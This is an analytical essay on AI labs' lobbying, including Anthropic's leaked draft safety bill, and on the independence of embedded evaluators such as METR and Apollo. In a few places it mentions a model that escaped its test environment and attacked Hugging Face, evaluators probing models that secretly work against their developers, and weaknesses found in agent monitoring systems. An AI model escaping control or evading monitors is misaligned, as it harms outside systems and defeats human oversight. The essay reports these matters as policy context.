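In September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the US Senate to license advanced AI, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about the EU's planned AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. The act would put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted to count general-purpose models among them. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. If so, most duties would fall on the customers.

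The two requests are compatible, since Altman wanted licences for models above a high level of capability and the paper concerned a product OpenAI already sold. But wanting strict rules for future models and light ones for its current products is a convenient position for a company. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments in Brussels and would also have benefited, so OpenAI was probably trying to avoid costs rather than shut out competitors.

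The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted, but so did several larger companies. It's impossible to tell from the text alone whose lobbying mattered.

Altman later turned against licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. By autumn 2026 the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

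OpenAI has repeatedly asked for federal rules in place of state ones. Its August 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047 said that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. It argued similarly about SB 53 in 2025 and in its federal framework of June 2026. A company can reasonably prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but Congress had no such law ready in 2024, so in practice OpenAI was asking California to do nothing. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, pointed out that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, complained that Altman kept calling for regulation and then opposed it when a real bill appeared.

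Meta has been more consistent, opposing most of these rules both in public and in its lobbying. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

Meta and Google also belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national AI standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

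### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 offering to support SB 1047 if he changed it. The company wanted to limit the state's power to punish developers before a model had caused harm, drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, narrow whistleblower protections, and remove a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy huge amounts of computing power.

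The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so the state should let developers write their own safety plans and hold them responsible if something went badly wrong. This is a serious argument for a young technology, but it relies on the fear of lawsuits to prevent disasters that might cost more than any company could pay.

Most of these changes would have helped every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and any start-up that raised enough money to join them. Removing the identity checks would have helped Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing and had both invested in Anthropic. None of the requests would have put a new burden on a smaller company. Amodei says Anthropic also thought the $100 million threshold was too low, and raising it would have exempted some challengers.

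In August the legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, but it kept the identity checks. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. That is good evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the text, although Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

### The proposed freeze on state laws

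In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, and that this annoyed White House officials. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also opposed the ban in public. He pointed out that no federal law required the leading labs to disclose their safety policies, and called for a national transparency standard (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

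The Senate removed the freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic can't claim much of the credit. But the company lobbied against the freeze even though it would have spared Anthropic from the laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed, and doing so angered an administration that could hurt its business. Its private lobbying also matched what Amodei was writing in public.

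Anthropic took the same position a year later. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the company asked Congress to leave state rules alone until a federal standard existed. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

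Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill has four main duties for large developers, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). They would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and warn the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings.

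To block a model, the department would have to go to a federal court in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

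The draft would override state requirements for public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

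Anthropic's position changed noticeably between June and November:

| | June framework | October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Documents missing, evaluation inadequate, or significant risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Model's abilities pass a limit and its safeguards haven't kept up |
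| Who would test it | Independent evaluators, perhaps with public or pooled funding | Evaluators who register with the government but certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| What would happen to state laws | Congress could override some, but only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Congress would override those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed |

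Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, judged the draft by the condition Anthropic had set in June. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his complaint that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. By the company's published standard, then, the draft should not have overridden any state law on AI safety. This is the clearest gap in Anthropic's record between what it said in public and what it asked for in a document.

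### Would the draft make a dangerous model harder to stop?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make it even harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would take powers from the states and set a very high bar for the federal government. He also objected that the judge had to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. That requirement does tilt the decision against blocking the model, though his objection is slightly unfair, since the judge would hear the case only because the department alleged an imminent catastrophe.

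The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the casualty figures. If a model could guide an amateur through a year's work on a biological weapon, a judge might not call the disaster imminent while it is a year away, even though the danger is greatest if the government acts late.

Anthropic took its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and write about. The draft would instead use them to limit when the government could invoke an emergency power to stop a model.

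Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less hostile than Calvin. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other frontier labs had. He liked its provisions on continuing audits and evaluators' access to information, but thought it was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. In particular, the draft did not require evaluators to hold a licence. He expected them to compete for customers by offering cheap audits that caused the labs as little trouble as possible.

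Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including its rules on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. He worried most that the draft would be hard to strengthen. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules once the state laws were gone. Jack Clark of Anthropic had recently said AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as the following year. A company that expects such rapid change has a strong reason to want rules that officials can update.

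thezvi thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. The company did have reasons to be afraid. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that emergency powers and broad rule-making would be the easiest parts of a law for a hostile president to abuse.

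This fear could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide. It might even explain the unlicensed evaluators, because the administration would otherwise control the licences. It doesn't explain why the draft would restrict state courts, which the president does not run.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) gives a different explanation, that the draft would leave regulation to a "comparatively friendly federal government". The administration was generally friendly to the industry, but it had just shut down Anthropic's best products for weeks.

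### Anthony Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later in a reply quoted by thezvi. Cimino said the draft was an attempt to turn the June framework into legislative language for a few offices that had asked to see it, and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He added that some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to put into a bill.

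He admitted that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He said the draft already preserved whistleblower laws and the states' ordinary liability law, under which victims can sue for harm. But he said some members of Congress would not pass any safety law unless it limited regulation in some way.

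Cimino said a power as large as blocking models needed protection against abuse, but the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use it. He added that the bill would not replace other national security powers. That seems to conflict with the draft's ban on other agencies suspending a model, and the revised text would need to resolve this.

Cimino also pointed to changes Anthropic had made after the summer's incidents. The draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, and it would require labs to report when a model escaped its test environment and got into outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack on Hugging Face even though it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. thezvi called the power over internal use "a big improvement".

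He was not satisfied with the rest. A company that circulates a bill tells legislators what it would accept, and they usually bargain down from there, so the draft was a poor starting point if Anthropic wanted more than it contained. He also disliked the timing, because Republicans still controlled Congress and might have passed a weak law with pre-emption before the new members arrived in January.

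Cimino's argument about political compromise soon lost much of its force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, announced that her bill would let stronger state laws survive. (Bullock had argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that an earlier federal proposal would do more harm than good because it overrode too many of them.)

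Eleven days after Trahan's announcement, Amodei also called for a federal minimum that states could exceed. InfoCom reports that under his plan companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules. The change addresses the main complaint about pre-emption. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may have seen which way Congress was moving. Its lobbying on the new version of the FRONTIER Act should help show which, especially if its lobbyists ask to restore the old clause.

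### Weak rules and excluded rivals

The draft supports the safety advocates' charge that Anthropic asked for rules too weak to restrain it. Anthropic's critics often cite the draft as further proof of regulatory capture, but David Sacks's charge is different: he thinks Anthropic wants rules that would exclude competitors.

As Baker Botts notes, the framework behind the draft covers only the biggest developers. A weak power to block models would therefore help the largest companies, including Anthropic's closest competitors. In October 2026, for example, eight states suing OpenAI wanted a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. The draft's limits on state courts might have protected OpenAI from such an order. A company trying to become the only builder would have little reason to protect its main rival in this way.

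Smaller developers would also gain a little, because they could avoid SB 53's light duties without taking on the federal ones. When a growing company first had to hire evaluators, self-certified ones would probably cost less than licensed ones.

The two groups of critics would change the bill in opposite directions. If Congress licensed evaluators and let the Commerce Department set safety standards, as Hashim and Bullock would prefer, the rules would be harder to evade. They would also cost more to follow and give officials more chances to delay new companies, which Sacks fears. Legislators can reduce this conflict by applying the strict rules only to the largest developers and setting deadlines for the department, but they probably can't eliminate it.

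The October draft is evidence that not everything Anthropic asks for is meant to keep competitors out, though the company could still lobby for a weak rule in one bill and an exclusionary rule in another. The draft is also the best evidence so far that Anthropic protects its own freedom of action even when doing so somewhat reduces safety.

### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, but on a much wider range of issues. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

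Some of this lobbying has nothing to do with safety. Mother Jones also reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 over a year in California to promote policies that favour building data centres. The company needs data centres to train its models, and a legislator can learn little about that request from its public warnings about AI.

Companies and their executives have put far more money into elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation, said it had raised $125 million by the start of 2026. Its main backers include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million of their own money in 2025. OpenAI's calls for mandatory rules are less convincing while its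 president helps fund a campaign against strict ones.

Meta put $65 million into its own election effort and then took the unusual step of withdrawing $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that thezvi quotes. The remaining $40 million and Leading the Future's $125 million add up to about eight times Anthropic's donation. The comparison is rough because it mixes money raised with money spent, and because Anthropic is not the only donor on its side.

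These donors have commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in AI start-ups, and Meta would have to obey most of the proposed laws. The safety advocates who attacked Anthropic's draft mostly don't sell AI, but some had other interests in the bill. Bores had sponsored a law that the draft would override, and Hashim also quotes AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies and would gain influence if audits became stricter.

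### What two studies found

Two academic studies have looked at the industry's influence more broadly. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a means of influence, meaning that companies affect which problems officials discuss. Experts identified advocacy, which includes lobbying, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

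The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Their worries are closer to the objections to Anthropic's draft than to Sacks's accusation. But the study had a small sample of 17 people and recorded only what they believed about companies' behaviour. It also appeared before the fights over SB 53 and the ten-year freeze, so it is weak evidence of how the labs lobby now.

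In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, based on earlier research and media reports, then marked each example they found in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to check that the categories worked and 75 Reuters articles to measure how often each mechanism appeared.

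The study found 249 instances, about two and a half per article. The most frequent categories were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", the study's term for violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. These are arguments for weaker rules, so a company lobbying for compulsory safety tests would be unlikely to use them.

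The total of 249 is hard to interpret because reporters write more about disputes than about ordinary meetings, and one article can contribute several instances. The definition is also very broad. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking a law without having captured the people who write or enforce it.

Neither study shows that a company's influence changed a particular rule. Wei and colleagues collected opinions about how influence works, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Birhane and colleagues do cite the EU's code of practice, in which human-rights protections became optional over successive drafts while the industry took part in the drafting. To show that companies caused the change, a researcher would need to compare the companies' submissions with each draft and find out why the drafters accepted what they proposed.

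The Illinois audit law would be a good place to try this because legislators amended it partly to meet Anthropic's concerns. A researcher could ask the sponsors to identify who requested each amendment, then check whether the audits find less than they would have under the original text.

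## What could a lab do to show that it does not want to be the only builder?

Researchers may need years to establish who shaped the Illinois audit law and why. A lab that wants to be believed sooner has to do something that people can check now and that a company with worse intentions would avoid.

### Motives and arguments

A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof leaks stands to make money from the repair. That gives her a good reason to check the attic, but the roof may still leak. Similarly, Anthropic's interest in regulation is a reason to check its claims about AI, but it doesn't show that they are false.

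A lab's motive matters more when outsiders cannot check its claims. Anyone can assess Amodei's argument that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model without considering his motive for making it. But when Anthropic reports that an unreleased model behaved badly in a test, outsiders have only the company's word, so they have to consider its interests when deciding how much to believe. A lab with a stake in the outcome can also mislead people without lying, by choosing which results to publish.

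In September 2026, Townhall published a column by Erick Erickson that accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Erickson disclosed at the end that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of it at his request. It makes sense to check the column's claims one at a time, since Claude's role neither makes it a confession by Anthropic nor gives a reason to dismiss it. According to the column, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, led Anthropic's first big funding round, but Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor in its 2021 announcement. The column's argument that audits burden start-ups more than lawsuits do is more reasonable.

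### Cheap talk and costly signals

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser with a stake in the decision can communicate when there is no penalty for lying. Suppose the danger of a new model is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows the value. Legislators want rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the lab wants them 0.1 stricter. If legislators believed every figure, the lab would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. Legislators would learn to subtract 0.1, so the lab would report 0.7, and soon they could learn nothing from the lab's figures.

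The lab can still be honest if its message is less precise. Suppose it says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and legislators respond with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the lab wants a strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Below 0.3 it prefers the milder rule, and above 0.3 the stricter one, so it never gains by lying. With a bias of 0.1, no scheme with more than two messages works. With a bias of 0.25 or more, legislators should ignore the lab altogether.

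Legislators who listen to Anthropic have a harder problem, because they don't know the direction of its bias. David Sacks thinks it wants rules that are too strict, and critics of its draft federal bill think it wants rules that are too weak. But a company can face legal action for lying in a prospectus, and California's SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so claims made under those laws deserve more trust than claims made in a podcast interview.

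Michael Spence described a way round the problem in 1973. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but studying takes able people less effort. Suppose an able worker would need 3 in extra pay to make a course worth the effort, a less able worker would need 6, and employers pay graduates 5 more. The able worker gains 2 by enrolling and the less able one would lose 1, so only able workers enrol. Employers can then identify them by their diplomas, even if the course teaches nothing. If everyone needed only 3, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing from the diploma.

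Expense alone doesn't make a signal convincing. Suppose a reputation for fairness is worth $5 billion to a lab, whether or not it wants a monopoly. An honest lab could earn that reputation by giving $3 billion to safety research, but a lab seeking a monopoly could do the same and still come out $2 billion ahead. A convincing action has to cost a lab seeking a monopoly more than it costs an honest one, and it may cost the honest lab almost nothing.

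A lab can care about safety and still want to be the only builder, so showing that it cares is not enough. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for four months, which suggests that it cares about safety, but a lab that wanted to be the only builder because it thought itself the safest might have done the same.

### Which promises would a would-be monopolist avoid?

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence that it does not want to be the only builder. The law binds the biggest labs most, but it burdens them so little that a firm hoping for a monopoly could also have supported it. Supporting a rule that shrank the leader's advantage, such as the version of Amodei's speed limit that makes only the leader wait, would be stronger evidence.

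A lab can also obey a rule before it becomes law. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent delay and 14-day waiting period as first steps towards following his proposed legislation, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". This is weak evidence, because a would-be monopolist could easily wait two weeks. The bigger weakness is that the lab can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its pledge to pause. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called that change the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, after which outsiders can only decide how far to trust the company's judgement.

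A lab could make a promise harder to abandon by depositing, say, $1 billion with a trustee, who would give the money to charity if an outside evaluator found that the lab had broken it. A lab that meant to keep the promise would expect to get the money back. The deposit would have to be larger than the gain from cheating, which for a frontier lab could be many billions of dollars.

A lab could publish every request it makes to legislators. This would do little harm to an honest lab but would embarrass one that had asked for clauses to exclude its rivals, so it is one of the best signals available. Anthropic published its June framework, but the public saw its draft bill only when Politico printed it. A lobbyist could avoid disclosure by asking for an amendment over lunch or getting a trade association to ask for it, so the lab would also need to log spoken requests and requests from groups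 it funds, and leave legislators free to contradict the log.

Erickson complained in a column that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which costs a company more as it sells more. Amodei's November principles keep companies liable even if they have followed the rules. But a firm seeking a monopoly might accept liability to win the market, and victims can't collect more than the company and its insurers can pay. Accepting liability is a better signal that a lab is confident in its product's safety than that it is willing to share the market. A lab could strengthen the signal by setting aside money for victims without asking for a law that would make every start-up do the same.

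A lab could share its safety methods with rivals, as Volvo did when it let other carmakers use the three-point seat belt it introduced in 1959. Anthropic has given away software for testing how models behave, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on competitors copying safety work like this. But a would-be monopolist might also share safety methods, since a rival's accident could lead to stricter regulation of the whole industry. Sharing is more convincing when the method also makes money, because a lab planning a monopoly would keep such a method to itself. Training from human feedback is one example. Amodei and others at OpenAI helped develop it partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

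A lab could also pay for its competitors' computing power. When the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI offered researchers access to their own models. That access helps a climate scientist but does not help anyone train a rival to Claude. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, but the legislature has to fund it. A training run at SB 53's threshold costs about $140 million, less than Anthropic's revenue for a day in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic gave start-ups that much computing every year, with no conditions, it would help create competitors.

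A lab could promise not to buy a rival or sign exclusive deals for chips, and ask the Federal Trade Commission to put the promise in a binding order. This would be more convincing than supporting competition law against other companies, such as Google or Nvidia, because the lab would be giving up methods it could use to become the only builder.

A lab that supports a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, may be conceding little. Congress has renewed parts of the Defense Production Act of 1950 more than 50 times, and a company that likes a law will lobby for its renewal. The concession would be larger if renewal depended on an independent finding that the danger remained and that new companies were still entering the market. A sunset clause could also reduce safety if a good rule lapsed because Congress was busy.

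The most relevant promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Keeping this promise would show that OpenAI does not want to be the only builder, but a company that did want that could still make it, because OpenAI decides whether a rival has the right values and is close enough. Anthropic describes itself as safety-conscious and expects very powerful AI soon, and OpenAI still competes with it.

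The charter's promise has two other problems. Keeping it would leave fewer builders, so it shows only that OpenAI might accept not being the last one. And if two companies agreed that one would stop competing with the other, they could break the antitrust law that already makes pacing agreements risky. OpenAI could lawfully leave the market by itself, but it would need careful legal advice before "assisting" a rival.

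A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, would bind an AI company to give away a large share of any extreme profits. Suppose a lab promises half of its annual profit above $1 trillion. If it has a 1 per cent chance of earning $3 trillion a year, it expects to give away $10 billion a year. A lab whose plan for a monopoly raises that chance to 20 per cent expects to give away $200 billion a year. The clause therefore costs the would-be monopolist 20 times as much, as Spence's argument requires.

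The clause does less to restrain someone who wants power rather than money, because a company could give away half its profit and still control the technology. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to donate 80 per cent of their wealth has the same limit. A company could also rewrite the clause before any windfall arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, by which time investors had begun to think such returns were possible.

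| Commitment | Nearest real instance | Would a firm seeking a monopoly do it at the same price? | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing rules that bind the leader most | Anthropic and SB 53 | Yes, unless the rule cuts its lead | How the law defines a leading model |
| Obeying a proposed rule early | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, if the wait is short | The lab can stop obeying |
| Publishing all legislative requests | Anthropic's June framework, in part | Probably not | Spoken requests and trade groups |
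| Accepting liability | Amodei's November principles | Possibly | Damages larger than the company can pay |
| Sharing safety methods | Anthropic's testing software | Yes, unless the method is also profitable | Keeping back the valuable methods |
| Funding public computing | The 2024 research pilot | Not if start-ups can train rival models with it | Offering only access to the lab's own models |
| Inviting competition enforcement | No clear example | No | Supporting cases only against others |
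| Sunset clauses | The Defense Production Act | Yes, if it expects renewal | Routine renewal |
| Promising to assist a rival | OpenAI's charter | It would make the promise but not keep it | The lab judges whether the conditions apply |
| Windfall clause | OpenAI's former profit cap | Not if it wants money | Rewriting the clause before profits arrive |

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

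Most of these commitments are worth little unless an outsider can see whether the lab keeps them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

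Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started on that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

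OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. METR would study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), Transluce would review the company's own tests, and Goodfire would examine the models' internal workings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought their access fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

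Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much the details matter. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo could meet and often approve the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who is not, reached much the same conclusion.

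Even generous access can leave evaluators short of time. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave them six days on site. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers.

METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing confidential material, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updates* also lists exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which testers found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents, probably more than an evaluator deferential to the labs would have found.

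Redactions are a more serious limit. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data for its November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, admitted that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider cannot tell which one explains most of the redactions. A government official with clearance could read the missing passages and report whether safety required each cut.

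Evaluators can check whether Anthropic's models are dangerous and whether it keeps its safety promises, but a company could pass both checks and still plan to drive out its competitors. To address the suspicion that it has such a plan, Anthropic would have to let an evaluator read its lobbying files and its strategy papers on competitors.

### Who chooses and pays them?

For now the labs choose their evaluators. METR relies on donations and says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Its policy used to be less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it would consider gifts from individual lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. METR raised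 commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly needs a lab's money, but it still needs labs to give it access.

The American Conservative claimed that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, pays for part of METR's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's list of supporters does not name Open Philanthropy, but it ends with "many others", so Open Philanthropy could still be one of them.

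The same list supports a broader version of the criticism. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Jaan Tallinn's giving. Anthropic named both men as investors in its 2021 announcement. So some of METR's money probably comes from people who have had a stake in Anthropic, though METR's website does not show how much of it does.

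METR has been open about its personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, was at Open Philanthropy when Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quoted her in 2025. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants. But few people outside this small circle know how to test a frontier model, so a strict rule on independence could leave a lab with evaluators who lack the expertise to test its models.

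Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business also evaluates Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The American Conservative wrongly reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over that time. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its work, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, but it has not published the price. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

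Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires, which said evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it seems to fail that condition.

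### How accountants dealt with the same conflict

Companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that concealed huge debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying for their audits but changed much else about how auditing works.

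AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules, such as AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry, and gives the example of a member organisation whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors need not disclose their stakes in AI companies.

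| Problem | Remedy for accountants | Situation of AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Managers pick a friendly auditor | Independent directors of an American listed company choose the auditor | Labs choose |
| The auditor wants to sell the client other services | American law bans most consulting for audit clients | Accenture evaluates Claude and helps businesses adopt it |
| The auditor grows too close to the client | The lead partner changes every five years, and EU companies must usually change firms after ten | No general limit |
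| The auditor hopes for a job with the client | Members of the audit team wait a year before taking a top finance post there | AEF-1 misses pending job offers, according to Bak-Coleman |
| Nobody checks the auditor | A public board inspects audit firms | No equivalent body |

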